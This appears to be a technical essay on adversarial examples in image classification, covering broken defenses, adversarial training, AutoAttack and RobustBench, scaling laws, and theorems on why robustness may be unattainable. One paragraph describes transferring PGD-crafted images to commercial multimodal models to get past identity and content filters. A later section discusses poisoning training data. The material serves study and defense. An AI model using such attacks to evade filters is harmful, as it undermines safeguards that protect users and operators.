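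Attackers also chose which defenses to test. In 2024, Sabre's impossible numbers showed potential attackers that it would probably break, and an attacker who fails to break a defense after a week has nothing exciting to publish. The 2018 and 2020 retests are better samples because the researchers reported every defense they had selected. Still, the 2020 selection was not blind. Tramèr and colleagues included *The Odds are Odd* because they thought it relied on a common misconception, and k-Winners-Take-All because it took gradient masking to an extreme. They chose at least one other defense because they expected it to be strong, and they broke that one too, reducing its accuracy to under 0.5%.

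Conference reviewers reject many defenses with obvious flaws, so the published ones should be better than average, but reviewers also favor bold claims, which lets in some of the worst measurements. Agents that could reliably attack research code would remove much of this uncertainty, because someone could then test all 211 distinct defenses. A defense that survived would be as informative as one that failed.

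*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) objects that the whole record comes from a narrow class of defenses. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely available software library, includes 31 defenses against adversarial examples, and all of them modify the model, either to filter out altered inputs or to classify them better. A company could also protect the system around the model, for instance by detecting the unusual queries an attacker sends while studying it. This protection doesn't count under the standard threat model, which assumes the attacker has the model from the start.

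Eykholt and colleagues also argue that, after so many breaks, reviewers reject new defenses on mere suspicion, which leaves researchers little motive to improve them. Carlini sees the opposite fault in reviewers. But both think the field demands near-perfect protection against an extremely powerful attacker, and that more modest work suffers. If they are right, the record contains few attempts at easier versions of the problem, and its failures are weak evidence about whether those versions can be solved.

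Guarding the surrounding system would not make the classifier robust, however, and some attackers need to query it very little. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD to compute altered images on publicly available vision models. Commercial models whose parameters they could not see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, misread the same images. In tests on identity and content filters, the attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. This is good evidence that current products are still vulnerable, but weaker evidence that the vulnerability cannot be removed, since the companies may not have prioritized robustness to such changes.

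In the 2022 slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compares the record with the history of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher used throughout the internet. Carlini says AES was "basically perfect" within six years. After more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

Cryptographers, however, had large advantages. When they designed AES in the late 1990s, they could draw on half a century of mathematical theory, which robustness research still lacks. They worked in a public contest, where rival teams had a strong incentive to attack one another's ciphers. Their task was also easier, because a cipher's designer may choose any method of scrambling that resists attack and can be reversed with the key, while a classifier has to match human judgments that nobody knows how to write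 down as a formula. This last difference may make robustness permanently harder than encryption, but the other two concern the field's maturity and organization and could change.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame much of the failure on how the field organized its research. They argue that researchers concentrated on improving their scores and neglected rigorous, standardized testing, which led to improvised defenses that seemed to work until someone tested them properly. On this account, the thousands of papers were not independent or equally serious attempts, because many designers repeated a known mistake and few tried hard to break their own defenses.

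That reply makes the nine thousand papers much weaker evidence that no robust classifier exists, but it does less to support optimism about the field. The researchers whose defenses were retested in 2020 had read about obfuscated gradients, and several argued at length that their defenses did not rely on them. Sabre's designers said the same in 2024. All of these claims were wrong, so knowing about the flaw was not enough to avoid it. Carlini had hoped to find in 2020 that defenses had "undeniably" improved, but he could not tell whether they had.

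Carlini argues that progress has stalled even in the best work, in response to the objection that one can always find a weak paper to break. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 seemed to rise steadily until 2020, but by his reading it then leveled off.

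## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the defense that held

All the networks on that curve were trained with some version of adversarial training, the main defense that held up in the 2018 retest. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on one-step adversarial examples in 2014. Mądry and colleagues replaced the one-step attack with PGD and specified exactly what the training should achieve.

### Training against the worst case

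Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimize E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 ] over all θ

Here E is the average over images x and their labels y. The attacker solves the problem inside the brackets, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If the trainer could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no image would have an adversarial example within the budget, whatever method an attacker used to look for one.

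On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues repeated three steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within its budget.
2. Run seven steps of PGD on each image against the network as it currently stands.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and nudge the parameters in the direction that lowers it.

The last step needs justification, because changing the parameters also changes which alteration is worst. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem allows the trainer to treat the worst alteration as fixed while computing the gradient. Neural networks are not perfectly smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply. In the experiments, however, the loss on attacked images fell steadily throughout training.

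The method needs a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on examples from a one-step attack, it adapted to the narrow set of images that attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn to classify unaltered images. For their main CIFAR-10 results, Mądry and colleagues made a standard network ten times wider.

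### Why adaptive attacks did not break it

An adversarially trained network is an ordinary network with different parameters. It has no rounding step, random choice or clean-up procedure between the image and the loss, so an attacker can compute an accurate gradient directly. The natural attack on such a network is the one its designers used in training, so their own test was already close to an adaptive one.

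The defense depended on PGD being a good search method, since otherwise the network might have learned to resist PGD and nothing else. The evidence indicates that PGD was good enough. Restarting it from 100,000 points found no peak in the loss much higher than the others, and Uesato and colleagues' gradient-free attack found almost nothing that PGD had missed. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues ran PGD with budgets much larger than those used in training. On ordinary networks the resulting images looked like noisy copies of the original photographs, but on adversarially trained ones they often looked like pictures of another class, which would be unlikely if the gradients were masked.

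Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited other researchers to attack the networks. RobustBench now lists their method at 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 45.8% they had measured, so years of better attacks have lowered the figure by less than two points. The lower figure is still not certified, and the network fails on more than half of the test images under attack. But unlike most of the defenses retested in 2018 and 2020, the network was about as robust as its designers had reported.

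### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Defenses are hard to compare when each team chooses its own attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to adjust. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and maximize different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead alters random square patches of the image, keeping the changes that raise the loss.

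An image counts as a success for the defense only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly on some classifiers, but at least one always worked well. Even attacks with similar overall success rates often fooled a network on different images, so combining them gave a lower and more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

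RobustBench ranks defenses with AutoAttack. It generally excludes defenses that make random choices or run an optimization loop while classifying, unless they come with a proof, because such features often just obfuscate the gradient. A designer could still tune a defense to withstand AutoAttack's four attacks, so RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and records the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for each model.

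This policy changes which model ranks first. Bunzel reports 75.28% for the most robust model, which is the AutoAttack score of MeanSparse. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that flattens small variations in its internal signals. An adaptive attack using BPDA lowered the score to 73.10%. The same network without the operation scores 73.71%, so RobustBench ranks the plain version first.

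MeanSparse had also seemed to raise another network's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adaptive attack reduced it to 68.94%. For both networks, the measured robustness was lower than without MeanSparse, as had happened with thermometer encoding in 2018. AutoAttack is a much better test than most designers used to run, but it can still overestimate the robustness of a defense that interferes with gradients.

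### Has progress stopped?

The table tracks the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, using the lowest figure RobustBench lists for each model. The top row is Mądry and colleagues' network.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Additional training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | none |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | photographs from outside CIFAR-10 |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | photographs from outside CIFAR-10 |
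| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | photographs from outside CIFAR-10 |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images |

Carlini was right that progress slowed after 2020, but it did not stop. An attacker could fool the best network on 56% of images in 2017, 34% in 2020 and 26% in 2024, so robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points in the first three years and by about 8 in the next four.

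The ranking has had no new record since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still lists the 2024 model first. However, Bunzel points out that the newest model in the catalogue dates from 2024, so the lack of a new record may partly reflect a lack of new entries. Researchers are still improving the method. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy from giving the classifier an extra training signal, taken from the internal representations of an image generator. Those gains are over the standard recipe at the scale tested, which was at most 50 million synthetic images.

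Much of the improvement in the table came with more training images and larger networks, which raises the question of whether enough of both would solve the problem.

### How far scale could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to answer it by deriving scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's performance from the resources that go into it. Their basic formula is:

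L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. The researchers estimated the constants from experiments. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains however large N and D become.

Almost all the training images came from image generators, so Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on how realistic the images were. They measured realism by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million images from seven sources. The sources' FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. They fitted the formula to results from some of these sources, and it also predicted the results on two they had held back.

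Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier record-holding models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Using the same training compute as one of those models, they trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest run produced the 73.71% model that now ranks first. It took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which is a lot for a network that sorts tiny images into ten classes. Adversarial training takes so much compute because every update requires a new attack on every image. With a ten-step attack, an update takes about nine times as much compute as in ordinary training.

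With unlimited data of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. The researchers estimated that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ operations to reach that score. That is about a billion times the compute used for the current record, and it would take 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years.

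The compute estimate shows convincingly that scaling up present methods is not a practical solution. The ceiling is less certain, because it comes from extending a fitted curve across nine orders of magnitude and then converting the predicted loss into an accuracy. A more complicated formula gave a similar value for E (0.52 instead of 0.48), but it relied on the same training runs. Those runs all used one family of networks and one training recipe, and a better recipe could have a different curve. In a modest example from the paper itself, more efficient settings matched an earlier record with 20% less compute. A scaling law can support the abstract's claim that "perfect robustness is impossible" only for the methods it describes.

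### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected the ceiling had another cause. The benchmark assumes that a change of at most 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. If that assumption is sometimes false, even a perfect classifier will lose points.

AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions and rated each answer as high or low confidence. The three people averaged about 64% correct, and GPT-4 got 44%. Each person scored at least 21% lower than on the unaltered versions of the same images. If people classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling law.

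That leaves an error of about 10%, but some of it came from images that still fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This made 727 images invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In most of them, no object was clear enough to recognize. The other 39% of the invalid images were deceptive. The network and most of the participants gave the same wrong answer because the picture now seemed to show something else.

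This problem gets worse as networks improve. A small change that fools an ordinary network usually looks like faint noise to a person. As Tsipras and colleagues' pictures suggested, adversarially trained networks rely more on features that people also use, so an attacker has to change those features to fool them.

Part of the gap between 73.71% and 100% therefore comes from how the benchmark defines success. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimated human score rises to 96.46%, so people are still about 17 points ahead. The invalid images account for a little over a quarter of the network's failures. In the rest, at least by this rule, the attacked image still matches its label and the network gets it wrong.

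The study was small, and the participants all worked on the project. Because the attack targeted the network, the human score does not measure how well people would do against changes designed to fool *them*. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark, or designing attacks that preserve what a picture shows. Removing images is only a partial fix, because attacks on a different network may spoil different ones.

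### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on unaltered images. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of them correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Bunzel checked all 186 robust models in the RobustBench catalogue for the same effect. The table gives their average shortfall in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points, compared with the best ordinary model and with an ordinary model of the same or similar design. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset similar to CIFAR-10, with 100 classes.

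| Images and budget | Robust models | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind a similar ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs. It is still approximate, since about half the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact one. Only two of the 186 models beat their ordinary counterpart, both by less than half a point. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models fall about 6 points short of the best ordinary model, a smaller gap than average.

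Tsipras and colleagues argued that this cost may be unavoidable, and constructed an artificial task in which it provably is. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

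Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right more than 99% of the time, while one that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift the means of all the weak features to point to the wrong label. The average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is hardly affected, because 0.06 is small compared with the distance between +1 and −1.

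Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the dilemma. If a classifier's clean error is at most e, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most:

e · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 1% clean error can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 4% clean error at most 76%.

The 19% comes from inputs on which the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. On clean inputs, they disagree when the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of cases. A classifier with 1% clean error can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it has to follow the weak features on at least 80% of them. Under attack, they disagree when the strong feature is right and the attacker has reversed the weak ones, which is 95% of cases. These inputs look exactly like the earlier ones, so the classifier still follows the weak features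 at least 80% of the time, but the correct answer is now the opposite. It is therefore right on at most 20% of the 95%, which is 19%. In the remaining 5% of attacked cases, both kinds of feature point to the wrong answer, and a classifier could be right only by making many more errors on clean inputs.

More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is in the task itself. But the theorem shows only that such tasks exist. It would explain the results on photographs only if photographs contain many faint clues that are accurate together and easy to reverse. People seem to be both accurate and robust, which suggests that the theorem does not explain those results. Tsipras and colleagues reply that machines have outscored people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile clues that people ignore.

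### Are the classes too close together?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested the idea that accuracy and robustness conflict because images of different classes lie too close together. They compared every CIFAR-10 training image with every training image from another class. Even in the closest pair, some pixel value differed by 0.212, or 54 levels out of 255. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels falls far short of both distances. The researchers found similar gaps in three other datasets after removing a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

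They then proved that such separation makes a perfect classifier possible. Suppose that every possible image of one class is at least 2r away from every image of another. The classifier assigns an image to whichever class has the nearest member. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others, so the answer stays correct. With the distances measured on CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.1, more than three times the change an attacker is usually allowed. The proof does not apply to the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, because its classes overlap.

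The phrase "every possible image" is the weak point, because nobody has a list of all possible cat pictures, and a new photograph of a cat may be far from every cat in the training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the collections. Their proof shows that a classifier exists if those images are representative, but it doesn't show how to learn one.

The deceptive images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study suggest that the classes may be closer than the measurements imply. Changes of at most 8 levels made some photographs look to people like another class. If the altered images count as real members of that class, the classes are in places no more than 8 levels apart. A classifier that kept the original labels would score well on the benchmark but disagree with people on those images.

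Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to training. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attack on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of its test images. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random neurons during training, raised the robust accuracy of one of their best networks from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its clean accuracy. This fits the later gains from synthetic images, since both dropout and synthetic images help a network handle images it has not seen.

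Clean and robust accuracy have risen together since 2017, which rules out a fixed exchange of one for the other. The two could still conflict, because the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits only the best possible combination, and networks below such a limit can improve on both. A network that matched the best ordinary models on clean images and matched people on attacked images would show that no serious conflict exists at this perturbation budget. One of the closest models on RobustBench, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

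## The theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions

Tsipras and colleagues proved their theorem for one artificial task. In 2018 several other groups proved broader results that cover every classifier on families of tasks. These results all rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny.

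### An experiment with two spheres

One of these results came from a toy problem in which a network has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) used spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The obvious classifier puts the boundary at a distance of 1.15 from the center, so an attacker has to move a point by at least 0.15 to fool it.

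Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. It then classified 20 million new points without an error. They attacked it by running PGD from points on the inner sphere, projecting the result back onto that sphere after every step so that the correct answer never changed. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. Because every altered point was as legitimate as the original, these errors can't be explained by some researchers' suggestion that attacks push an input away from the kind of data a network has learned about.

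Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, and its results show how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have errors near most points. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) with one coefficient for each of the 500 axes, and it classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside that range. The estimated error rate was still far below one in a billion, because the deviations along the 500 axes cancel out on a random point. An attacker can move the point so that they add up instead. When the same network was trained on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were within the range and it had no adversarial examples.

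They also proved a limit for any classifier that makes some errors on the inner sphere. If its accuracy there is p, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about:

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions and Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution below a, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. In 500 dimensions, a classifier with 1% error therefore has an error within about 0.10 of a typical point. To double that distance, the classifier would have to cut its error rate to about one in 600,000. Three very different networks, the largest with 29 million parameters, all came close to this limit during training. The design of the network therefore made little difference on this task, and the only way to become much more robust was to make far fewer errors. Gilmer and colleagues said that even if the same were true of real images, it would not make robustness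 impossible.

### The proof for the sphere

Their theorem applies only to classifiers that make mistakes, but Shafahi and colleagues used a simple fact about spheres to prove a result that applies even to a perfect one. The squares of a point's n coordinates on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, that is about 0.018. Nearly all of the sphere's surface lies within a few hundredths of the equator, whichever direction someone picks as north.

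Suppose that the images of each class lie on such a sphere. Write V for a class's peak density relative to an even spread. V is 1 if the class covers the whole sphere evenly, and 10 if it evenly fills a tenth of it. The proof has five steps:

1. A classifier divides the sphere into regions, one per class. Choose a class whose region covers at most half the sphere. Only one class can fail this condition, since two regions cannot both cover more than half. Everything outside the chosen region then covers at least half the sphere.
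2. Expand this outside part by adding every point within a distance ε of it, measured along the surface. An image of the chosen class that lies in the expanded set is either outside its region already, in which case the classifier gets it wrong, or an attacker can push it out with a move of at most ε.
3. The size of the expanded set might seem to depend on the shape of the regions, which could be extremely complicated. An isoperimetric inequality removes this difficulty. The best-known inequality of this kind states that a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with a given area. The version for spheres, which Paul Lévy proved, states that among all sets covering at least half of a sphere, none grows less than an exact half-sphere when expanded.
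4. An expanded half-sphere covers at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface.
5. The safe points, which the classifier gets right and an attacker cannot push out, are the ones left over. They cover at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface. The class can be at most V times as dense there as an even spread.

The probability that the classifier gets a random image of the class wrong, or that an attacker can fool it with a move of at most ε, is therefore at least:

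1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2)

With n = 3,072, V = 1 and ε = 0.05, this comes to 98.6%. The distance from the pole to the equator is 1.57, so 0.05 is a short move. On an ordinary globe, it is just under three degrees of latitude, and extending the southern hemisphere that far north would add only 2.5% of the globe's surface.

Nothing in the proof depends on how the classifier works or how anyone trained it.

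### The cube

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so images lie in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Cubes are harder to analyze than spheres because no single shape always expands the least. Shafahi and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate is an independent draw from a normal distribution. Under that distribution, the sets that expand least are half-spaces, the parts of space on one side of a flat boundary. Applying the normal cumulative distribution function Φ to each coordinate turns Gaussian points into points spread evenly over the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. Sets in the cube therefore expand at least as fast as the Gaussian result implies.

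Let U be the class's peak density relative to an even spread over the cube, and suppose again that the classifier assigns the class at most half the space. For changes of ℓ2 length ε, the probability that a random image of the class is misclassified or vulnerable is at least:

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The theorem as originally printed has 2π instead of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that this is a typo and that the proof gives the form above. At ε = 1, the misprinted bound would give a guarantee for densities up to about 3,400, whereas the correct bound gives one only up to 145.

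| ε | Misclassified or vulnerable if U = 1 | Density U above which the bound is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | no guarantee | empty for every class |
| 0.5 | at least 85% | 6.9 |
| 1 | at least 99.3% | 145 |
| 2 | more than 99.9999% | 3.6 million |
| 3 | practically all | 36 trillion |

The number of dimensions matters, even though it does not appear in the formula, because the cube's diameter grows as dimensions are added while the move needed to fool a classifier does not. For CIFAR-10 the diameter is about 55, and two random points in the cube are typically about 23 apart. A move of length 1 is tiny by comparison, just enough to change one of an image's 3,072 numbers from one end of its range to the other.

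The column for U = 1 describes the extreme case in which each class covers the whole cube evenly. Two such classes would be identical, so no classifier could tell them apart. If ten classes divide the cube equally without overlapping, each has U = 10, and the formula gives 93% at ε = 1 but no useful bound at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

Shafahi and colleagues also give a tighter version, which takes into account the share f of the cube that the classifier assigns to the class:

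1 − U·[1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) + √(2π)·ε)]

With f = 0.1 and U = 10, at least 94% of images are misclassified or vulnerable at a budget of 0.5. The theorem therefore gives a strong bound for evenly spread classes at the ℓ2 budgets researchers use.

The guarantee is much weaker for the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The simple formula gives no guarantee there even at U = 1, and the tighter one gives only 13% for ten equal classes. One reason is that the proof covers only changes of ℓ2 length up to 8/255, or 0.031, although an ℓ∞ attacker's changes can have ℓ2 length up to 1.7. But no proof that applies to all classifiers could do much better. For example, a classifier could answer "cat" exactly when one particular number in the image is below 0.5. An attacker who can move each number by up to 0.031 can change the answer only when that number is between 0.469 and 0.531, which is true of about 6% of the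 cube. Shafahi and colleagues found that classifiers like this nearly match their bound, and concluded that inevitability is inherently harder to prove for ℓ∞ changes in a cube.

A separate theorem covers an attacker who may alter a few numbers by any amount. It shows that changing k of an input's n numbers is enough to produce an adversarial example with probability at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). For an evenly spread class of images the size of CIFAR-10's, changing 128 of the 3,072 numbers raises that probability to at least 99%.

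All of these guarantees weaken as a class becomes more concentrated in part of the cube, and in 3,072 dimensions even a slight restriction on each number greatly increases U. If a class avoids the top 1% of each number's range but is otherwise evenly spread, U is 0.99⁻³⁰⁷², or about 26 trillion, and the simple bound guarantees nothing until ε is about 3. If each number is confined to half its range, U is about 10⁹²⁵ and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube. An attacker who can move an image that far can replace it with a different one. Whether the theorem applies to photographs therefore depends on how densely real classes are packed, which has to be measured.

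### Any set of errors expands

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalizes the sphere and cube results, proving a version for every space in which measure concentrates. It defines a concentration function α(ε) as the largest share of the space that can lie farther than ε from a set covering at least half of it. In a concentrated space, α falls quickly as ε grows.

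Their theorem first shows that if a classifier gets more than a share α(ε₁) of inputs wrong, then more than half of all inputs lie within ε₁ of an error. Otherwise, at least half of all inputs would be farther than ε₁ from every error. By the definition of α, all but a share α(ε₁) of the space would lie within ε₁ of that half. Since the errors take up more than α(ε₁), at least one of them would also lie within ε₁ of that half, which is a contradiction. The definition of α then applies again to the inputs within ε₁ of an error, because they make up more than half the space. With a further move of ε₂, an attacker can therefore reach an error from all but a share α(ε₂) of inputs.

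The Gaussian distribution gives the clearest example. If a set has probability Φ(a), expanding it by ε gives a set with probability at least Φ(a + ε). For a classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs, a = −2.33. An attacker who can move any input by 4.65 can cause an error on at least Φ(2.33), or 99%, of inputs.

The distance of 4.65 is the same in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions it is large, because a typical Gaussian point is only about 1.25 from the center. In 3,072 dimensions a typical point is 55 from the center, so the attacker changes the input by about 8% of its length. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 dimensions, the change is about 1.2%.

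The same holds for inputs made of random bits. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, calculated that an attacker can raise a classifier's error from 1% to 99% by flipping about 2.34√n of n bits, or about 234 bits in an input of 10,000. They stated that neither their theorem nor the others then available covered the distributions that produce images or voices.

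Mahloujifar and colleagues listed several other concentrated spaces, including the set of all orderings of n objects and any input made of independent parts. A training set is such an input if its examples are drawn independently, so the argument also applies to an attacker who tampers with training data. Suppose a network trained by a deterministic method has a 1% chance, over random draws of the training set, of getting a particular test image wrong. An attacker who sees all 50,000 training images and replaces about 680 of them with other correctly labeled images can raise that chance to 99%. Independence is much more plausible for training examples than for the pixels of a photograph, since neighboring pixels tend to be similar.

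### Images from a generator

A different approach is to make assumptions about how images arise. Image generators commonly start from a list of d random Gaussian numbers, called latent variables, and turn them into a picture. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that images come from a generator of this kind and that it is smooth, meaning that a small change in the latent variables makes only a small change in the picture. If moving the latent variables by a distance t never moves the picture by more than L·t, and no class contains more than half of the images, then the share of images whose classification an attacker can change by moving at most η is at least:

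1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²))

The proof applies the Gaussian inequality to the latent variables, then uses the generator's smoothness to convert the result into distances between pictures. At η = 2L, the share is at least 83%. If pictures are scaled to have the same average length as the latent vectors, about √d, a change of 2L is small for a smooth generator with many latent variables and large for one with few.

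The generator could have produced the altered images in this theorem, so a defense cannot remove the problem by projecting inputs back onto realistic images. The theorem still holds if the generator only approximates the true distribution, with an allowance for the size of the mismatch. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers will share many adversarial examples, which may help explain why Szegedy and colleagues' altered images fooled networks they were not designed for.

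To see what the bound implies in practice, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 latent variables on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. They calculated that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the images by changes of a tenth of the image's ℓ2 norm. For a picture of medium brightness, that is a change of roughly 3, about six times the usual ℓ2 budget. The adversarially trained network they tested could be fooled on a quarter of images by changes of only 0.2% of the norm, one-fiftieth of the size in the bound. The theorem therefore leaves much room for improvement and does not explain why current networks are so fragile.

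### What counts as an adversarial example

Some of these theorems cover perfect classifiers and others do not, because they define success for the attacker differently. Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, h for the classifier's answer and c for the true label. Diochnos and colleagues distinguished three definitions:

- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier changes its answer.
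- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer no longer matches the original's true label.
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the altered input.

The definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original and the change does not alter the true label.

Whether a perfect classifier counts as robust depends on the definition. Suppose the two classes are the northern and southern halves of a high-dimensional sphere. Nearly every northern point is very close to the southern half, so an attacker can almost always change a perfect classifier's answer with a very small move. This counts as a successful attack under the first two definitions, even though the moved point really is southern and the new answer is correct. Under the error-region definition, the attacker must reach a point that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect classifier has no such points, so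 it is completely robust.

Mahloujifar et al. and Gilmer et al. measure the distance to actual errors, so their theorems apply only to imperfect classifiers. The theorems of Shafahi et al. and Fawzi et al. cover perfect classifiers, but the "adversarial examples" of a perfect classifier may be inputs whose true label has changed. Such inputs exist because the classes are close together, which no improvement in the classifier could change.

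This matters for the argument from human vision, because people's judgments also divide the cube into regions, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies to people too. Suppose that people recognize 90% of cat pictures and that no change of ℓ2 length 1 alters their judgment of those pictures. The bound at ε = 1 then implies that the peak density of cat pictures is at least 131 times that of an even spread. So if people are this robust, cat pictures are too concentrated for the theorem to rule out robust classifiers.

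Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude that if only large changes can fool human vision, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. So anyone who cites these theorems as proof that no robust image classifier exists must also accept that small changes can fool people on most images.

### Assumptions and escapes

The table sets out what each theorem requires.

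| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Classifiers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | spread evenly over a sphere | any that makes errors on the sphere |
| Shafahi and colleagues | on a sphere or in a cube, with a limited peak density | any, for each class to which it assigns at most half the space |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | drawn from any concentrated space | any whose error rate is not negligible |
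| Fawzi and colleagues | produced by a smooth generator from many Gaussian numbers | any, if no class contains more than half the images |

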